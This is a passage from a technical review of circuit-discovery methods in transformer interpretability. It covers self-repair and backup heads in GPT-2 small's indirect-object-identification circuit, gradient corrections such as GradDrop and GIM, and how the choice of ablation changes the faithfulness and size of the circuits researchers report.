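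Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit of their method is hard to demonstrate, because its circuits are about as faithful as existing ones. They describe the contribution as largely theoretical, but suggest a practical use in combining tasks. If one task uses an edge and another requires its removal, knowing that the edge is one input of an OR gate shows that the first task can do without it.

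The experiments also give little evidence about how large a complete circuit would be, because they fixed the number of edges in every comparison. Each spare edge that the combined search added replaced another edge.

### Which heads share an OR gate?

To label the edges, Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit with a denoising circuit of the same size. They called an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both. The sizes have to match because a larger noising circuit, for example, would include many ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit left out, and the rule would mislabel them as AND.

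Even with equal sizes, the rule mislabels part of the toy OR gate. ACDC keeps one of the two inputs under noising and both under denoising. The input kept under noising is therefore in both circuits, so the rule labels it ADDER and labels only the other input OR. The same happens with AND gates, with noising and denoising swapped. The labels are correct for EAP, which keeps neither OR input under noising, but the rule should undercount OR and AND edges for ACDC and Edge Pruning.

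As a check, the researchers removed one or two edges that led to the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect, which was nearly guaranteed because a noising search had already rejected these edges for having little effect. The results for AND and ADDER edges are more informative. Removing a second AND edge added little to the damage from the first, while removing a second ADDER edge added a lot.

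They then matched the ACDC edges on the IOI task with the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For instance, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, as when an induction head needed input from both a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head. We would expect this pattern if OR gates represent interchangeable copies and AND gates represent successive steps of an algorithm.

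The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, although name movers are the standard example of heads that others can replace. Cutting a name mover's edge to the output does not change what the backup heads receive, so they do not respond, and the contributions of the three name movers add up. The gate analysis finds copies that are active together, but it is not designed to find heads that contribute more when another head fails.

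The share of OR edges depended heavily on the algorithm. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also found few AND edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms select edges. ACDC keeps every edge above its threshold, but the other two favour edges with large individual effects, and a gate's effect is divided among its inputs. If a gate contributes 0.8 through two edges, each is assigned 0.4 and is more likely to be dropped in favour of an ADDER edge. None of these proportions therefore measures how redundant GPT-2 small is.

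### Correcting gradient scores

Self-repair also makes it harder to estimate the effect of whole components with gradients. In the example of a primary head $P$ and a backup that writes $1 - P$, the direct effect of $P$ and the backup's response cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero. When they cancel only partially, a small error in estimating one of them can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose ablating a head directly lowers the score by 2 and later layers restore 1.9, for a true total of −0.1. If the gradient overstates the restored part by 5%, that part becomes 1.995 and the estimated total is −0.005, which is 20 times too small.

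Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe this failure and correct it with a procedure called GradDrop. They compute the gradient once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the part that flows back through that layer. They then combine the absolute values of the resulting estimates $\hat{I}_\ell$ into one score:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell\big| .$$

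Suppose the head in the example is in a 12-layer model and one later layer does all the restoring. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.005. The sum is 2.05, and dividing by 11 gives about 0.19. This overstates the true effect of 0.1 but is no longer close to zero. An overestimate is less serious than a miss because the researchers use the scores only to decide which components to actually ablate.

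They tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, and it greatly improved the scores of the neurons that the plain gradient had missed most badly. For two of the three worst misses, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation usually occurs only on particular prompts. They recommend leaving it out for such averages. It also requires one extra backward pass per layer.

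GradDrop helps with primary components whose loss other components compensate for. It does little for an idle backup, which has almost no output to remove in the intact model. Kramár and colleagues also point out that they judge their estimates against the total effect of ablating one component, which self-repair can make small. Better estimates of that effect cannot solve the OR gate problem, because ablating either input alone has no effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags unreliable gradient scores and uses a second-order term to recalculate only those, so it has the same limitation.

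Edin and colleagues instead estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts at once. The softmax inside an attention head can hide losses, so they raise its temperature to 2 during the backward pass. This flattens the attention weights and gives more weight to positions with different content.

Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and their effects on the output are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first position's attention score is $0.495 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0)$, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become roughly 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031. The exact derivative also requires dividing by the temperature, which still leaves a gradient about three times as large as before.

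The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also holds the scale of the normalization layers fixed, as Rushing and Nanda had recommended for ablations, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $Q = 4X$, $K = 5X$ and $X = 3$, then $QK$ is 180, and setting $X$ to zero reduces it by 180. The usual gradient estimate of that reduction is 360, because it counts the change once through $Q$ and again through $K$.

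On the MIB benchmark, GIM averaged a performance ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP. Circuits with ratios above 1 score higher than the full model, presumably because they leave out components that lower the score, such as the negative name movers. On the benchmark's other measure, which rewards closeness to the full model, GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at separating helpful components from harmful ones, but this is not evidence that its circuits contain more of the model's backup components.

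They also removed each of the three changes in turn, but only when scoring the importance of words in a prompt, which takes less compute than finding circuits. Fixing the normalization scale and halving the gradients usually made a large difference, while the softmax correction often made little. With Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, one measure of quality (higher is better) fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the fixed scale, to 0.45 without the halving, and to 0.68 without the softmax correction.

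A joint estimate is appropriate if the change under study would affect all the interchangeable parts, but it exaggerates a part's importance if the others would keep working. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting attention scores. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and models, and they leave open how to tell in advance which parts a change will affect together.

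## Looking for backups after removing the main circuit

Automated searches usually start from the intact model, where a backup does little. Wang and colleagues instead found the backup name movers by removing the name movers and looking again. Gong and colleagues generalized this into a method called conditional co-ablation. A researcher supplies a set of primary heads, and the method scores every other head by how much more its ablation matters once the primary heads are removed.

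### Measuring the growth in a head's effect

Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set of heads $M$. Ablating head $u$ alone changes the logits by $z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$. If the primary set $S$ is already missing, ablating $u$ changes them by $z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$. To compare the two changes, Gong and colleagues turn each one into a single number. For a change $v$, let

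$$E(v) = \text{mean over prompts of}\;\Big[\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. This is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with likely tokens counting more. It is zero when all logits move by the same amount, since such a shift leaves the probabilities alone. The score of head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = E(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - E(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}).$$

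Suppose only "Mary" and "John" are possible, each with probability 0.5. Ablating a backup head alone has no effect, but ablating it after the name movers are removed lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1. Its score is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. An irrelevant head scores 0. A head whose ablation lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 in both situations also scores 0, because it already mattered before the name movers were removed.

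The score should be negative for a head such as 10.7, which suppresses the right name less once the name movers are removed. The method therefore targets heads that become more important and misses the part of self-repair that comes from weaker suppression.

### What the intact model cannot reveal

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based on how single heads behave in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once they are removed. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup, and let the logit of the right answer be

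$$q + (1-q)\,b .$$

A second head, $n$, is just as active as the backup but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model $q$ is 1, so the logit is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating either head changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both. Any score computed from these activities, ablation effects and gradients must therefore be the same for both heads. With the primaries removed, the logit is $b$, so ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

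The proof covers activations, gradients and single ablations, but not a head's weights or where it attends. Real backups are also never perfectly dormant. In the results below, two other measurements of the intact model work well for finding the documented IOI backups.

A second result explains what the growth score picks up. Suppose removing primary head $P$ lowers the logit difference by 0.5, removing backup $B$ lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 3. The interaction between them is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses do not explain:

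$$I_{PB} = 3 - 0.5 - 0 = 2.5 .$$

Removing $B$ after $P$ costs 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which is the effect of $B$ alone plus the interaction. With two primaries, $P$ and $Q$, the effect of removing $B$ last is the effect of $B$ alone plus $I_{PB}$, $I_{QB}$ and a three-way term $I_{PQB}$. In general,

$$z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}} = \sum_{R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}},$$

where the sum runs over all subsets $R$ of the primary set, including the empty one. The growth score uses this total without measuring the terms one by one. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers, it takes 283 runs over the prompts, compared with 567 for a version that measures each pair and ignores higher-order terms. The total can hide interactions of opposite sign that cancel.

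### Recovering the eight documented backups

The main test uses zero ablation on the IOI circuit, with the three name movers as the primary set. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight backups from the original list placed. They report the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

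The growth score reached 0.941. Among the standard scores computed on the intact model, the gradient method with the GradDrop correction did best at 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603. (The abstract of an earlier version gives 0.91, 0.82 and 0.33 for the same three methods.) Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so just over half of the improvement over single ablation comes from subtracting the effect the head already had. Taking the difference between GradDrop scores computed with and without the name movers raised that method's result to 0.938.

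The task behind the 0.941 figure is easier than it looks, because all eight backups are in the last three layers, which contain only 33 of the 141 candidates. A rule that ranks those 33 heads above all others, with no particular order among the 33, would already score about 0.91. Comparing heads within the last three layers is more informative, and there the growth score reached 0.909 and single ablation 0.691.

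The ranking is also less accurate at the top than the overall score suggests. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the top eight heads, and six are among the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gave an ROC-AUC of 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction because it fits their decomposition and avoids dividing by very small numbers. However, subtraction favours heads with large effects. In the intact model, ablating just one of its top eight heads lowered the logit difference by 0.112 on average, more than twice the 0.046 for a documented backup.

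The ranking depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers took the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Removing only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with all three lowered the score to 0.74.

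Normalization doesn't explain the result either. When the scale of every normalization layer was fixed at its value in the intact model, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983 and the documented backups kept about 81% of their growth.

Two simple measurements of the intact model do nearly as well or better. Heads whose output size rises and falls with that of the name movers tend to be backups, and this co-activation score reaches 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" from the last token reaches 0.96, though it requires knowing what a name mover does. The documented backups are therefore hard to find with ablations and gradients on the intact model, but other measurements of it can find them.

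### How much of the repair the eight backups carry

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, before and after removing the name movers.

| Direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
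| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples, and the model loses only 0.28 of its margin. But the backups account for slightly less than half of the repair. The other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, account for the rest. McDougall and colleagues, using a different ablation, attributed 39% of the repair to those two heads. If the share is similar here, the eight backups and the two negative heads account for nearly nine-tenths of the repair, and the remainder comes from heads outside the published circuit or in its earlier classes.

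Changes in direct contribution do not prove that the backups help preserve the answer, so the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs to stop them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot have contributed to this drop, since removing the name movers does not change their outputs. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90, even though only four of them are on the original list. Heads missing from that list therefore also help compensate for the loss of the name movers.

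The backups' response was gradual. The researchers scaled the name movers' output down in steps of a quarter and, at each step, measured the average damage from ablating one documented backup. It rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. The increase was nearly linear, like most of the responses Ahmad and colleagues measured.

### Closing the gap with the wrong heads

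If a circuit is incomplete because it lacks the backups, adding them should make it respond to damage as the full model does. Gong and colleagues measured how far the logit difference falls when they remove the name movers, once in the full model and once in a circuit running alone. Their incompleteness score is the gap between the two falls. This test is much narrower than the 2022 criterion, which covers every possible removal.

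A circuit built around the primary heads had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads by growth score narrowed the gap to 0.24, smaller than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. The table compares several ways of choosing eight heads. Its last column gives the average distance between two logit differences, one measured after removing the name movers and the chosen heads from the full model, and the other after removing the name movers and the documented backups.

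| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Distance from documented knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Growth in effect | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of effects | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
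| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Choosing the heads with the largest raw effect after the name movers are removed gives the smallest gap, 0.18. Only one of these eight heads is a documented backup, and freezing all eight caused a drop of only 0.03, so they barely responded to the removal. Most of them matter with or without the name movers. Adding them to the circuit happens to bring the size of its response to the removal closer to the model's. A low incompleteness score on one removal therefore doesn't show that the added heads are backups. A researcher who kept adding heads until the gap closed could end up with a circuit of plausible size made up largely of the wrong heads.

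The growth score does better on the knockout comparison, but Gong and colleagues are generous in calling the match close. Removing the name movers and the documented backups together lowers the logit difference by only 1.30, so an average distance of 0.99 from the documented knockout is large. Random heads were not much further away, at 1.24. The match is more convincing over the full distribution of predicted tokens, where the KL divergence from the documented knockout was 0.17 for the growth score and 0.47 for random heads.

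The original list is also an imperfect standard, since Wang and colleagues chose its eight heads by their direct effect after the same knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, set aside the strongest contributors as primaries, and kept five weak ones. Three of the five were documented backups. The other two, 11.1 and 11.6, are not in the 26-head circuit, but Ahmad and colleagues had separately labelled 11.6 a backup. As a group, the five heads contributed more when the name movers were gone, and freezing them reduced the repair.

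Adding these two heads would bring the circuit to 28, but that count isn't final either, because the growth score ranks heads and has no cutoff. The researchers took the top eight to match the length of the original list.

### Other mechanisms and other models

No other circuit has an agreed list of backup heads, so to test the score elsewhere, Gong and colleagues compared it with a direct measurement of repair. They removed a primary set of heads, froze one remaining head at its output from the intact model, and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this in GPT-2 small for four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), with three prompt templates each.

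The growth score and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.123. It was highest for the name movers, at 0.204, and close to zero for the duplicate-token heads, at 0.030. This may be partly because most heads do hardly any repair, so their order is largely noise. Even so, with a correlation this low, researchers can use the score to pick heads to test, but not to estimate how much repair each head performs.

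The researchers then applied the method to eight other models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they took as the primary set the four strongest induction heads, identified using sequences of random tokens repeated once. They removed these four together with either ten heads chosen by growth score or ten random heads. In all eight models, the removal that included the chosen heads did more damage, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5.

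This shows that the method finds heads that matter for repeating a sequence. It is weaker evidence that they are backups, because heads that were important all along would pass the same test. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten chosen by growth. The plain and corrected gradient methods, applied to the intact models, also did about as well on average, with mean factors of 6.6 and 6.9 compared with 6.7 for the growth score, so the advantage seen on the IOI task did not carry over. The experiment fixed the number of added heads at ten, so it does not estimate how many backups any of these models has.

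### A second search that found almost nothing

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) removed a circuit and then searched the rest of the model for another. Their task concerns animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing, such as a storm. They scored a model by its average logit for several hundred nouns for people minus its average for several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

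The researchers studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In each model, they ranked edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. These circuits were large, from 1,342 edges in GPT-2 small to 16,806 in Llama. The researchers then deleted the circuit from the graph and ran the same search on the remaining edges. In every model, the best circuit they found restored less than 0.05% of the difference.

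This seems to mean that an account of animacy need not include a spare circuit, but Punzo and colleagues say that the test does not rule out redundancy spread over many edges, or a backup that would appear only with other data or another objective.

The design of the test also makes a backup hard to find. Deleting only the 20 highest-ranked edges was nearly as destructive, and the best circuit in the remaining graph then restored at most 6%. One of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which appears to prepare information about the verb that all later components need, including any backup. Deleting that edge would therefore disable both the primary and backup routes, much as deleting "Mary" from the prompt would disable every name mover in GPT-2 small.

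The researchers' scoring method is a second obstacle to finding backups. They started from a run on the opposite sentence and inserted normal activations only along the chosen edges, so the deleted edges carried the opposite sentence's signal. The main route therefore still carried a signal, which favoured the wrong kind of noun, and a backup that responds to a missing signal would not have been triggered. The experiment is good evidence that these models have no second, separate path from the verb to the answer, but it doesn't show whether their later layers contain backup heads.

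### Removing heads in groups

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured how the three groups of IOI heads that write to the output depend on one another: the three name movers, the eight documented backups and the two negative name movers. On the original template, mean-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.869, compared with the 0.813 expected if the two effects simply added up.

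Gong and colleagues found a similar ratio. With zero ablation, they measured losses of 0.28 for the name movers, 0.30 for the backups and 1.30 for both together. In each study, the joint loss was a little over twice the sum of the separate losses.

The name movers interacted more strongly with the negative name movers than with the backups. Averaged over eight prompt formats, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and ablating the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would have raised it by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, because the negative heads have little left to suppress without the name movers. The difference, 1.83, measures the interaction between the two groups, compared with 1.08 for the name movers and the backups. With zero ablation, the interactions were 1.68 and 1.27, respectively.

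Erramilli then tried to predict the effect of ablating mixed subsets of the 13 heads. A model that treated the three groups as independent was off by 0.386 on average. Including the interaction between name movers and backups reduced the error only to 0.377, but including the interaction between name movers and negative heads reduced it to 0.259. The ablations often removed at least two name movers, which should have made the backups matter more.

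The study began with the published groups, so it could not have found new heads to add to the circuit. It does give a reason to keep the two negative heads. The naive circuit is faithful without them, but the name movers and the negative heads together explain more of how the model responds to damage than any other pair of groups. A full account also has to include how the groups affect one another, because a list of 26 heads with one importance score each would predict these ablations poorly. Even the three pairwise interactions are not quite enough, since a three-way effect of about 0.32 remained under mean ablation and about 0.60 under zero ablation.

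### Heads that only matter together

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar gap between single and joint ablations in much smaller models. Ye trained four-layer transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, to sort or reverse lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Some components had large gradients but seemed dispensable when ablated alone. In the ten sorting models, ablating one such component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them at once lowered it by 43.8 points.

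Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results. But that figure divides the joint loss by the average single loss, and a fair comparison would use the sum of the single losses. The ten models had about 35 attention heads of this kind, or three to four each, so the sum would be around 11 points and the true ratio closer to four. The results also vary widely between models. In one, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14, which shows no sign of redundancy. In two others, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero.

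Ye concludes that these components compensate for one another, but the data do not establish that. An answer counts as correct only if the entire list is right, so several small disturbances that are harmless individually can together make it wrong, even if no component changes its behavior. Freezing the remaining components while ablating one would help separate the two explanations, but Ye did not do this. Ye also did not test any pretrained language model.

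Whichever explanation is right, the heads belong in a full account of how these models sort. Ye presents the large gradients as a mistake because they exaggerate the importance of heads that the model can spare. For a circuit meant to be complete, ablating heads one at a time leads to a more serious mistake, because it would tend to leave out three or four of the 16 heads. Most of these models lose much of their accuracy when those heads are removed together.

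## How the choice of ablation changes the reported size

Whether a head looks dispensable depends on what researchers put in its place and, in Ye's models, on how many other heads Ye removed with it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored three published circuits under different forms of ablation and got very different scores for the same circuit. Most searches stop once a circuit scores well enough, so the choice of ablation also affects how large a circuit researchers report.

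### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices. The last column of the table gives the settings Wang and colleagues used to score the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output, one connection, a full path from input to output | Whole outputs |
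| Replacement value | Zeros, mean, output on another text, random noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or all except those where the circuit uses the unit | All except those the circuit uses |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit or outside it | Outside |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

With the original settings, the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole outputs, so Miller and colleagues also tested the connections. The scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100% when they ablated connections and took account of the circuit's token positions. They find this worrying because that version of the test best matches the original claim.

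Testing connections is stricter because it also cuts links that run between circuit heads but aren't part of the circuit. The score still rises, probably because some of those links lower the logit difference in the intact model.

Ablating at every position gave lower scores. Resampling from sentences with three unrelated names also gave lower scores than averaging over them, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant. The score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. The last two results are consistent, because resampling amounts to averaging over a single sentence, whose names can still skew the circuit's output.

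The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. Averaging the two percentages instead, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave the lower scores in the retest. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

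The other two circuits were similarly sensitive. In one, Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so promoted a wrong answer. (The circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this does not refute them.)

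### From a lower score to a larger circuit

The more an ablation method lowers the score when applied to components outside the circuit, the more components the circuit needs to reach a given score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3, a circuit must keep 90% of it, and ablating each of ten heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 0.02 under mean ablation and 0.1 under zero ablation. The circuit passes with 2.8 under mean ablation, but scores only 2.0 under zero ablation, so seven of the ten heads must be added to reach 2.7.

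*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) measured how the choice of ablation changes circuit size in GPT-2 small. Its search resembles ACDC, but it tests whole heads and MLP layers instead of edges and permanently deletes the ones it rejects. One task was to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, such as CEO for "Chief Executive Officer".

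At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model. García-Carrasco and colleagues could remove at most about 20% of the non-embedding parameters with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP layers. Attention heads hold a third of the non-embedding parameters, so if the 20% consisted only of heads, zero ablation left about 58 of the 144 heads. They explain that zeros are more likely to give later components inputs they never normally receive. Zeroing also tends to shrink the residual stream more, which changes the final normalization.

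On IOI sentences, García-Carrasco and colleagues used mean ablation to remove 28.7% of the parameters with no errors, leaving about 20 heads. The pruned models contained only 57% of the heads they list as found by hand. They suggest that the missing heads contribute very little, or that a constant can replace them. A search that selects only for faithful output is also unlikely to keep backup heads.

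### An edge that belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation

It is hard to tell which of these sizes is right without knowing the true circuit, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "y, x, z, x, w", it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

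An MLP layer marks the tokens that are "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. The head also needs each token's position, which it receives through a direct edge from the input. The edge carries nothing else that the model uses.

An edge that carries only positional information to a head has the same value at a given position in every sequence. If a researcher resamples the edge from another sequence, the head still receives the positional information it needs and the output stays the same, so under resample ablation the edge is not part of the circuit. Zeroing the edge removes that information, so under zero ablation the edge is part of the circuit.

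*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used this model to compare three search algorithms. All three used resampling, but the ground-truth circuit consisted of the edges needed under zero ablation, and none of the algorithms recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to the edges needed under resampling and applied all three methods to edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

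"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" concludes that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation the circuit has to work out the positions itself, while under resampling it is given them. For indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, the paper recommends zero ablation if researchers want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

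### Less information or less repair?

No component in X-Proportion compensates when another is ablated, so the extra edge comes entirely from a change in the task. In a pretrained model, the replacement value can also change how strongly later components respond, and this effect is easy to confuse with a change in the task.

Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit difference, and a search drops any head whose ablation lowers that difference by less than 0.2. One kind of ablation triggers backups that restore 1.9, so the loss is 0.1 and the search drops the head. Another kind removes just as much information but triggers a repair of only 0.5, so the loss is 1.5 and the search keeps the head. In the first case, the search will then tend to keep whatever replaced the head, which may be one backup or several. The choice of ablation can therefore make the circuit larger or smaller for the same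 task.

There is some evidence that repair in GPT-2 small depends on the replacement value. When Erramilli switched from mean to zero ablation, the name movers interacted more strongly with their backups and less strongly with the negative name movers. When Ahmad and colleagues moved two name movers' outputs between their values for two similar sentences, most of the backups responded only weakly.

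A researcher could separate the two effects by fixing the later components' outputs and the final normalization scale at their values from the intact run. If two ablations then cause the same loss, their earlier difference came from the later components' responses. If the losses still differ, as they would in X-Proportion, the replacement values support the right answer to different degrees.

Self-repair probably matters less in Miller and colleagues' retests than in an automated search. The retests replace everything outside the circuit with fixed values, so only the circuit's own parts can compensate, whereas early in a search most of the model still can.

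### When the ablation does part of the work

An ablation can also make a circuit better at the task than the model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, and the words "Mary was happy" come before John gives someone a drink. An algorithm that drops every repeated name would have no name left to output. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John", though by a smaller margin than usual, and the circuit's margin is larger than the model's.

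| Times "Mary" appears | Logit difference, model | Original circuit (110 edges) | Circuit for these sentences | Edges in that circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 110 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive normal input only from the second "John". Mean ablation replaces the input from every other token, including the second "Mary". The heads can therefore detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, and the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John", the wrong name. In the full model, the heads detect both repetitions, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two names. They call the circuit's advantage "S2 hacking", after S2, their label for the second "John".

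This does not happen on ordinary IOI sentences, where only one name is repeated. The missing edges carry information that makes the task harder, so leaving them out raises the score. A search that accepts any circuit scoring at least as well as the model could therefore return a circuit that lacks these edges and is too small.

To match the model, Nainani and colleagues restored ten edges for each extra "Mary". This gave the circuit 9% more edges for two mentions of "Mary" and 18% more for three, but its 26 heads stayed the same. The correction worked much better with three mentions than with two. With two, the circuit went from 0.60 above the model to 0.50 below it. The gap shrank from 1.95 to 0.25 with three.

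### Why a search can miss the smallest set

After fixing the ablation, a researcher still has to find the smallest set of components that passes the test. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and looked for the components behind single predictions. Oskin divided the model much more finely than into heads, into 46,080 components that are each one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The set found depended heavily on the question asked.

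| Question about one prediction | Median number of components |
|---|---|
| How many account for 90% of the net contribution to the answer's logit? | 53 |
| How many account for 90% of all positive contributions? | 11,974 |
| How many account for 90% of all contributions, ignoring their sign? | 23,971 |
| How many top contributors must go before the answer changes? | 13 |
| How many suffice if all others at that position are zeroed? | 8 |

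The first three figures differ because most contributions cancel. The last two come from ablation, and the replacement value matters more when testing whether a few components suffice than when removing a few. When Oskin removed a few top contributors, replacing them with zeros, means or resampled values changed the answer at rates within seven percentage points of each other. A sufficiency test replaces almost everything else at that position, so replacement values make up nearly all of the input to the components that are kept.

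Oskin checked the result by replacing the removed components with a fixed linear map instead of zeros. The map imitates how each layer normally passes information along. One search then needed a median of 18 components, up from 16 with zeros. The figure of eight components comes from a different search on a different selection of predictions, so the choice of search may matter more here than what replaces the removed components.

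Oskin ranked the components by direct contribution and looked for the smallest number that must be removed, starting from the top, to change the answer. Binary search is a fast way to find such a number, but it can miss the smallest one if removing more components brings the original answer back. Suppose the answer changes if the number removed is 5 to 8, stays the same if it is 9 to 20, and changes again if it is 21 or more. A binary search over 1 to 32 first tries 16, which doesn't change the answer, so it continues only with larger numbers. It then tries 24, 20, 22 and 21, and returns 21 instead of 5.

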